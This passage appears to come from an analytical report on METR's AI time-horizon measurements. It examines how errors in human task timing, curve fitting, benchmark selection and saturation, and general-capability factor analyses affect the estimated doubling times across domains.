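They then timed people on a few of the problems. Four from the easiest group, supposedly fixable in under 15 minutes, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. Two from the one-to-four-hour group averaged 131.6 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The two groups were therefore only two doublings apart in the timed attempts, compared with 4.9 on the annotators' scale. Shrinking the whole scale by this ratio would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170, more than enough to explain the difference from METR's own tasks. Six problems are far too few for an exact correction, but the error is clearly large enough to matter.

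The effect also shows up when the same models have horizons on both sets of tasks:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. If the two sets of tasks had come from different domains, the horizon would have seemed to grow slowly in one domain and quickly in the other.

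Even with accurate timing, people with different backgrounds can produce different scales. In METR's small test on its own code, three problems that each took a maintainer 5 minutes took contractors 69 to 93 minutes, while one that took a maintainer 20 minutes took a contractor 113. Going from the shorter problems to the longer one is two doublings in maintainer time but only about half a doubling in contractor time. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the test had only four problems and the contractor's solution to the longest one got a poor mark. Part of the effect plausibly comes from fixed overhead. In recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues saw that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Such overhead lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones, which leaves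 fewer doublings between them and makes progress look slower.

Random errors in the recorded human times make growth look faster. They make the recorded times more spread out than the true ones, because many of the longest recorded times are too high by chance and many of the shortest are too low. This makes the fitted curve too flat, which pushes the weakest models' horizons down and the strongest models' horizons up. The effect should be larger for benchmarks with guessed times than for METR's own suite.

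Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's work, argues in a comment on Transformer, an AI news site, that matching trends across domains are weak evidence because their errors may be correlated. He says annotators guessed many of the times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI developers train hard for all of the benchmarks. He is right that the other domains don't independently confirm the software trend. But errors can only create a similarity if they push different rates towards each other. The known errors in human times go in both directions, so they could also hide a closer similarity.

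### How well the software trend holds up

The trend on METR's own tasks is much harder to overturn. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects short and long tasks alike should produce this pattern.

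If stronger people worked on the harder tasks, a bias he couldn't test, the long tasks would look too short relative to the short ones, which would compress the scale. Suppose the people who did eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did one-minute tasks. The scale between these lengths would then have 8.9 doublings when it should have 9.9, and the true doubling time would be about a tenth shorter than the measured one. A larger gap in skill would have a larger effect, but only a very large gap would change the software trend drastically.

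*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) examined the other steps of METR's analysis. METR had just corrected a fitting mistake, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too flat. As expected from the formula, the flatter curves had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling.

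METR also found that failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. The 50% point then moves further out, beyond most of the tasks in the suite. In an earlier note, METR wrote that better performance on hard tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon, because one slope has to fit both ends of the curve.

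METR tried about ten alternative curves to see how much the choice matters. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, while others made no assumption about the curve's exact shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable options differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The estimates for most other models changed less.

METR was least sure about errors in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of long tasks are mostly researchers' estimates, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

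The true lengths are unknown, so METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no error. The correction lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on models released before Claude Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain and that the real reduction for leading models could be from nothing to 60%.

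A correction that affects only the newest models changes the doubling time, but not by much over a long period. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction removes 0.65 doublings. If a horizon has doubled eight times in two years, subtracting 0.65 doublings lengthens the doubling time from 3 months to 3.3.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. When it left out the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%. The drop came mainly from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well.

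*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four trends of different shapes to METR's data. All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord proposes a simpler explanation of why longer tasks are harder. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggests that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole attempt. The chance of success would then be

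p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success: a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Ord's curve has no separate slope to estimate, so a model's 50% horizon determines its success rate at every task length. Under it, the 80% horizon is always about 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early version of METR's data gave horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord found that his curve fitted the results of six models about as well as METR's curve did, but he didn't formally compare the two. METR later tested the Weibull curve, a more flexible version of Ord's that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. It predicted unseen results about as well as METR's standard curve.

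Ord's model leaves METR's software trend almost unchanged. If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles every seven months. This would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time.

But the choice of curve could change the rate considerably on a benchmark with only overall scores and tasks of similar length. Around the 50% point, Ord's curve is as steep as a logistic curve with a β of about 0.96. If the score on such a benchmark rises from 20% to 60% in a year, the horizon doubles three times according to METR's shortcut, which gives a doubling time of four months. According to Ord's curve, it doubles only about 1.7 times, which gives a doubling time of just over seven months.

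The model could also explain why domains with very different horizons might share a doubling time. If general progress halved the failure rate per minute of human work everywhere, all horizons would double together, however far apart they started. But this requires failure rates to depend on human time in the same way in every domain, and existing measurements don't support that. Success falls faster with task length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's software tasks, and it barely falls with length for video. Ord doesn't claim that the model holds beyond METR's tasks. He also notes that tasks may differ in their failure rates, which would make the average curve flatter than the curve for any one task.

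Using a different human standard also changes the rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as the people METR timed, who also failed more often on longer tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The gap is large mostly because reliability falls with task length at similar rates for AI and people, so the two curves cross at a shallow angle and a small rise in one moves the crossing point a long way. If the slope is 0.6 for AI, a slope of about 0.43 for people makes the crossing point move 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon. METR thinks its contractors' failure rates were artificially high because its payment scheme encouraged them to give up early, so this horizon probably isn't a better measure of progress. The choice of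 standard still changed the rate far more than anything in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

### Why a stable software trend does not make domains comparable

Robustness checks on METR's suite reuse the same tasks and mostly the same human times. They can show that the doubling time doesn't depend on small errors in those times, but not that an hour of software work and an hour of contest mathematics are equivalent steps in difficulty for AI. Comparing METR's tasks with SWE-bench Verified is a more relevant test because the tasks, the annotators and the definition of human time all differ. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was half as long, even though both benchmarks measure software work.

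Nguyen and Fithian call this problem comparability: whether the same multiple of human time represents the same gain in ability wherever it occurs. For example, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the effective β there is close to zero and a small improvement produces several doublings. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. A flexible curve that allows for this flat stretch predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures they used, mostly because it predicted better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

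These irregularities largely average out across the software suite. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). So on these tasks, counting doublings is nearly the same as counting equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian caution that this holds only because the curve happens to be close to a straight line. They see no reason to assume that longer software tasks will continue the pattern, and suggest that human time may not be the best scale for robotics.

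Nobody has made the equivalent plot for computer use. If that domain had a flat stretch like the one in software, its horizon could rise tenfold with little real improvement. If difficulty rose steeply over the same range, a large improvement might produce only one or two doublings. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need results for individual tasks, timed attempts by comparable people, and scores for the same models in each domain. They could then compare the yearly gains in log-odds and the slopes, instead of only their ratio.

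## Benchmark selection and saturation

Even with perfect measurements of how long tasks take humans, the similar doubling times might not reflect how AI is improving in general, because the benchmarks aren't a random sample of work. People built them where they expected progress, and a benchmark shows a trend only if progress then happened. This selection could produce a narrow range of doubling times even if the true rates vary widely across all kinds of work.

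### How a benchmark gets into the comparison

People usually build a benchmark because they think AI systems will soon be able to do some of its tasks. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR wrote that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. It tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and AI, but accepts that selection bias is possible. In its cross-domain study, METR also raised the concern that selection bias may affect which domains have benchmarks at all.

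Many models must then have scores on the benchmark, and those scores must change. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from genetics to international law. When MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. MMLU therefore shows a clear trend only between 2020 and 2024.

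A score of zero shows that a model's horizon is short but not how short, and a perfect score shows only that it is long. There is therefore no measured doubling time for work on which AI makes no progress, or for work that AI mastered before anyone made a comparison. Epoch AI gives an example of the second kind, finding information in texts that would take most people days to read, which AI systems now do quickly.

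Some benchmark developers filter out questions that the best current models can answer, which can exaggerate later progress. Kwa and colleagues give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the developer keeps only the 500 or so that it gets wrong. On a second attempt, the model would get about half of those right, so its score would rise from zero to about 50% without any improvement in the model. Real filtering has a smaller effect because models fail many questions consistently, but it still inflates the first gains after a benchmark appears.

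### How similar useful lives could produce similar rates

A benchmark has a useful life, the period in which scores rise from near the bottom to near the top. During that time, the best horizon moves roughly from the length of the shortest tasks to the length of the longest. The doubling time is therefore about

time taken to cross the task lengths ÷ task-length span in doublings

A hypothetical benchmark has tasks from 4 to 80 minutes long. The longest task is 20 times as long as the shortest, a span of 4.3 doublings. If the best horizon crosses this span in 18 months, the doubling time is about 4.2 months. With tasks spread evenly over the span and a slope of 0.6, the average score would rise from about 24% to 76% over those 18 months.

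Suppose many developers build benchmarks with this span, each aiming at tasks that AI will master in one to two years, and their guesses are about right. The doubling times will then be between 2.8 and 5.6 months, which is within METR's range of two to six months for mathematics, science and software. So the similarity across domains could come from how far ahead developers plan.

When only overall scores are available, benchmarks that take about the same time to saturate could show similar doubling times even if their tasks cover different ranges of length. METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for these benchmarks. At that slope, a rise in the score from 10% to 90% counts as 7.3 doublings of the time horizon if all the tasks are the same length, and 8 doublings if they range from 4 to 80 minutes. If the rise takes two years, the doubling time is between 3 and 3.3 months, regardless of the type of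 work.

But this kind of selection wouldn't hide every slow domain. Suppose the horizon on the invented benchmark doubles every 20 months, as it did for Tesla's driving software. The horizon would take about seven years to cross the whole span, but the score would rise from 24% to 38% in the first two years, which researchers would probably notice. If the horizon doubled every five years, the score would rise only to 28% in that time, which could easily look like noise. The lack of very slow domains in METR's study is therefore weak evidence that such domains are rare. The lack of language-model benchmarks with doubling times of 10 to 20 months is stronger evidence, although METR's sample is small. The one clearly slow series, Tesla's, didn't come from a list of tasks chosen for AI.

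### Actual spans and lifetimes

If the rates were similar because benchmarks stay useful for the same length of time, benchmarks with wide spans would have shorter doubling times than those with narrow spans. The table below compares this prediction with four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Range of lengths | Span in doublings | Doubling time if crossing took 18 months | Measured doubling time | Time to cross at the measured rate |
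|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's single-step software tasks | 1 to 30 seconds | 4.9 | 3.7 months | About 9.5 months | About 4 years |
| METR's longer software tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 10.8 | 1.7 months | About 4.5 months | About 4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.9 minutes to 2 hours | 4.9 | 3.7 months | 2.3 months | 11 months |
| Mock AIME | Longest is five times the shortest | 2.3 | 7.8 months | About 3 months | 7 months |

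The first two measured rates are rough, each calculated from two models. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and the GPT-3.5 models of March 2022, the horizon rose from two seconds to about 30, or 3.9 doublings in 37 months. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months. The other rates come from the studies described earlier. The SWE-bench Verified range excludes problems that take more than four hours.

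The simple version of the argument fails because the crossing times range from seven months to about four years and the doubling times don't follow the predicted order. Mock AIME should have had the slowest growth, but its horizon grew faster than the one on METR's longer tasks. METR's single-step tasks and SWE-bench Verified have the same span, but their doubling times differ fourfold, partly because of errors in SWE-bench's human times and partly because the data cover different years.

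The argument is stronger for the two narrow benchmarks, which both take less than a year to cross. In competitive programming, the easy and hard LiveCodeBench problems are 2.3 doublings apart, so a doubling time of two to six months gives a similar crossing time of 5 to 14 months. For benchmarks like these, we can't tell from the data whether the domains share an underlying rate or people tend to build tests that last about a year.

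Benchmarks also have shorter useful lives than they used to. Kwa and colleagues observe that they saturate increasingly quickly, meaning that the best scores become too high to separate the models. Lee's figures allow a rough comparison between two benchmarks that lack human times. After correcting for guessing, the log-odds of success on MMLU rose by about 2.6 in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds, that would be a doubling every 7.6 months. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026, which would be a doubling about every five months, though the filtering of its questions may have inflated this rate. If benchmark developers were choosing tasks that AI would master after a fixed delay, useful lives would stay about the same. Their shortening suggests that progress has sped up or that developers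 have underestimated it.

### Saturation

Horizons become harder to estimate as scores approach the ceiling. METR found that β, the slope of the curve relating success to length, fell on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond as models improved. A likely reason is that a strong model's remaining mistakes have little to do with length, because ambiguous or faulty questions can be short or long.

A flatter curve can greatly change the horizon. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right, and all of them take people about the same time. Its horizon is 13 times that long if β is 0.6 and 160 times that long if β is 0.3. If β falls as a benchmark nears saturation, the horizon rises sharply even when the score hardly changes.

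Fixing β at 0.6 avoids this problem, but if faulty questions limit scores to 93%, the horizon can't rise more than 4.3 doublings above the length of a question, however good later models are. Saturation can therefore make growth look too fast or too slow, depending on how researchers fit the curve. METR's cross-domain method reduces both errors by ending each measurement when the horizon nears the length of the longest tasks.

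METR's software suite has too few long tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. None of the tasks takes people more than about 30 hours. As models start solving the longest ones, little evidence remains about where their success rate would drop below 50%, so the upper end of the interval around the estimate becomes much higher.

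| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 |

METR published the first three estimates in January 2026, before it corrected its fitting mistake. Lee reports the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, 3.7 doublings equal about 15 months of progress. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether this apparent acceleration was real.

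Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's uncorrected estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next leading model, to its public chart.

More long tasks would help narrow the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 3.5 doublings wide on METR's original suite and 2.1 on the enlarged one, which had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. But long tasks are expensive to time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to do it. METR's November 2026 update added tasks with much longer estimated times, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities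 still followed an exponential trend. Estimates are cheaper than timed attempts but less reliable, so some uncertainty remains even with longer tasks.

The software rate is therefore least certain for the strongest models of 2026. The shortage of long tasks could easily explain a difference between software and another domain over those months.

### Keeping only record-setting models

METR's cross-domain trends use only models that set a new record on their benchmark. This makes sense for tracking the best AI available, because small, cheap models would otherwise pull the trend down. But when measurements are noisy, some models set records by luck.

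Suppose researchers test ten models over a year, and all ten have the same true horizon. If the 95% interval for each measurement is a factor of two in each direction, the standard deviation of the error is about half a doubling. The highest of the ten measurements will then be about 0.77 doublings too high on average. The first measurement has no upward bias on average, so the record will seem to rise by about 0.77 doublings during the year, a doubling time of about 16 months, even though the models made no progress.

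Fitting a trend only to record-setting models shortens the estimated doubling time less when progress is fast. If the true horizon doubles three times a year, older models soon fall too far behind to hold the record by luck. Only the last few models can hold it, so the upward bias levels off and mostly raises the whole trend line. Picking records therefore inflates the estimated growth rate of slow trends more than fast ones, which makes domains look more alike. It can also hide real improvements for a while, because a model with a lucky high score keeps the record until a later model beats it.

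The example probably exaggerates the problem. Much of the error in a model's horizon comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models together, so it doesn't change which one holds the record. But METR says the errors in comparisons between models are only a bit smaller than the errors in the horizons themselves, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the previous best or 10% above it. A series limited to record-setting models would exclude the model in the first case and include it in the second.

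The filter also makes growth look smoother. It excludes models that do worse than their predecessors, so the horizon can never fall. A steady rise among record-holders is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than the same rise among all leading models.

### Witkin's criticism of the software tasks

METR's software trend would be a poor standard for other domains if its tasks were badly chosen. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the trend provides almost no evidence about whether AI can replace skilled workers. He points out that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, involve no cooperation or competition with others, and rarely penalize a single mistake. Among tasks longer than a minute, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made that its main result.

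These objections apply mainly to the horizon's length rather than its growth rate, since success rates rose about equally in the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. But even the messier tasks are much tidier than most jobs, so Witkin is right that the study can't establish the growth rate for ordinary work.

The leaked answers that concern Witkin could make models seem to improve faster than they really had, if newer models saw more of the solutions during training. METR's study used 46 task families from HCAST, which supplied most of its tasks longer than a minute. Witkin could check 35 of these families. Eleven of the 35 contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public without their solutions.

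When METR left out its public tasks, the 50% horizons of most models changed by only 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning problems that accounted for most of the drop. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend. These results don't fully answer Witkin, though, because METR counted solutions as public for only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its newer suite, a smaller share than he found, so the comparison may still have included some tasks that he considers exposed.

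Witkin also criticises METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. These choices wouldn't change the doubling time if they raised or lowered every task's measured time by the same proportion.

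Even errors that affect some tasks more than others matter less in METR's suite than elsewhere, because its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really twice as long, relative to the shortest, as METR recorded, the range would grow by one doubling, or about 8%. The same mistake would widen a benchmark's range of 2.3 doublings by more than 40%. Witkin's criticism of small samples therefore weakens the comparison between domains more than it weakens the software trend he was criticizing.

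In its January note, METR acknowledges one weakness in the recent software data. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that the times for most of the longest tasks are estimates, so a consistent error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### What selection cannot explain

Benchmark selection can't easily explain the long-run growth in AI's time horizon on software tasks, from two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in early 2026. A single set of tasks chosen to test what AI would manage a year or two later couldn't range in length from seconds to more than a day.

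METR built the shortest tasks in hindsight to measure models from before 2023. It says the trend would be little affected by whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. If GPT-2 and o3 are the only endpoints, those values give doubling times of 5.4 and 6.7 months. When Kwa and colleagues excluded the single-step tasks, they found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than growth over the whole period since 2019. The trend therefore doesn't depend on joining an easy set of tasks to a hard one.

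In the nine months after METR published its study in March 2025, the longest horizon grew about sixfold, doubling about every three and a half months. METR had chosen the original tasks before the models released in that period came out, so it couldn't have picked tasks because those models did well on them. It may still have favoured tasks that it expected AI to master soon, but that wouldn't make progress continue at the expected rate.

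Selection also can't explain why progress sped up in both software and cybersecurity, unless the choice of tasks distorted both in the same way. It remains a serious explanation for the similar rates on narrow benchmarks such as Mock AIME and LiveCodeBench, whose tasks span only a few doublings of the time horizon. For these benchmarks, a similar rate on a new set of tasks would be stronger evidence of a general trend if researchers chose the tasks without regard to what AI was about to master and published the results even if scores didn't improve.

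## Whether models share one general capability

If one general capability drives progress in every domain, a model that is strong in software should also be strong in mathematics, science and computer use. Models mostly follow this pattern. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. But newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so even unrelated skills would appear correlated.

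### Extracting a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale each column so that its scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Principal component analysis, the simplest method, finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If all the weights are positive, this sum is a kind of average score, and researchers often interpret it as general capability.

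The usual headline figure is the share of the total variance that the first component explains. If there are K benchmarks and each pair has a correlation of r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79 and found that the first component explained 79% of the variance. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had a correlation of exactly 0.79, the first component would explain 81%, compared with 8% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. The share of variance explained therefore adds little information to the average correlation.

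Factor analysis is a related method that separates the variance a benchmark shares with the others from the variance specific to it, including noise. Some studies report a factor's share of only the shared variance, which isn't comparable with a share of the total variance. To decide how many factors are real, researchers often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the factors larger than those in the random data.

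A large first factor doesn't show why the scores are correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern arises if each test draws on a sample of many separate abilities and the samples overlap. Coding and mathematics benchmarks could be correlated this way because both require a model to follow instructions and keep track of many steps.

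### One factor or several

Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: roughly, comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compressed the benchmark scores of about 100 public models into a few components. They proposed that all model families share these components and differ only in how efficiently they convert computing power into capability.

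Most studies from 2026 find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, although up to three components passed parallel analysis. The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

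In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component was smaller, explaining about half the variance. This analysis covered a wider range of skills than most, including watching videos, playing a factory-building game and operating a computer. Adding less similar tests lowers the average correlation, which reduces the share of variance the first component explains. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which probably made the first component look stronger than it was.

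Epoch AI found a second component, with positive weights on benchmarks of computer use and office work and negative weights on benchmarks of vision and very advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. If it is real, models with the same general score can still differ in whether they are better at computer use or mathematics, two of the domains that METR compared.

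Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them and developers have the resources. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

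Krakauer looked for specialisation by removing the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concluded that the general factor had masked separate groups of skills. But the average is almost entirely a result of the method. When the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as they did here, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −0.25.

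In the remaining correlations, science questions were grouped with contest mathematics, and simple arithmetic problems with short programming exercises. Krakauer interprets the first group as reasoning and the second as execution. The groups could equally reflect difficulty, since models approached the top scores sooner on the arithmetic and programming benchmarks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

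The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single capability in order to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. For each model and benchmark,

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The formula has the same shape as METR's curve for time horizons, except that difficulty is estimated from the scores instead of from how long the tasks take humans.

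A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. For example, a model from 2023 and one from 2025 can be compared through a third model that took some of the same tests as each. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark.

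The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary, because stretching or shifting the whole scale fits the benchmark scores equally well. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark scores per model and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, but predictions based on it are still fairly good. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Models from the same developer shared some errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's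 Gemini models did better.

### From ECI points to time horizons

Ho and colleagues also compared capability with METR's software horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85. The horizon doubles when C rises by ln 2 ÷ 3.69, or about 0.19 units. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so the doubling time is 4.1 months (range 3.4 to 5.0). Ho and colleagues give "around 5 months" in their main text but about four in a footnote, which matches this calculation.

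This also provides a check on a rule of thumb about the ECI. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models in METR's sample. Epoch AI gives the same figure without stating a success rate. In Ho and colleagues' units, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 0.84 or 0.68, depending on which of two Sonnet versions is used. One doubling is therefore between 4.5 and 5.5 points. The success rate should make little difference, because METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

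A gain of 0.55 units a year is 13 to 16 ECI points. At 15 points a year and five points per doubling, the horizon doubles three times a year, or every four months. This agrees with METR's recent software trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the conversion from points to doublings comes from METR's own horizons. That conversion also applies only to software, so each of the other domains would need its own.

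The formula is less precise for individual models, as a comparison with METR's original software estimates shows:

| Model | Capability (C) | Horizon from the formula | Horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
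| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The two Claude Sonnet models have much longer horizons than their general scores predict, while o1 and GPT-5 have somewhat shorter ones. The prediction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is off by one doubling, which equals four months of progress. Six models are too few to prove anything, and the two groups may have tested them with different settings. But the differences fit Epoch AI's finding that Claude models are unusually good at agentic work.

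The index also began rising faster at about the same time as METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues found a change in April 2024, when the yearly gain for the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Converted to software horizons, the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. Either a general capability or shared inputs could have caused the two measures to speed up together. However, the detection method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

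### The calendar objection

All these correlations could arise without any general capability. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by one unit a year, and developers release models steadily over three years. Each model's two skills also vary randomly and independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 units.

The variance due to release date is 3² ÷ 12, or 0.75, in both skills. The random variation adds 0.3², or 0.09. Only the part due to the date is shared, so the correlation is

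0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.09) ≈ 0.89

The two skills appear closely linked, even though a model's strength in one doesn't help predict its strength in the other once its release date is known. With 12 such skills, the first component would explain 90% of the variance, as much as in Krakauer's data and more than in most of the other studies.

The correlation depends on the length of the period over which the models were released. If they all came out within six months, the variance due to the date would be only 0.02 and the correlation would fall to 0.19. Epoch AI also notes about its own figures that benchmarks covering a long period have high correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's horizons, for instance, go back to a model from 2019.

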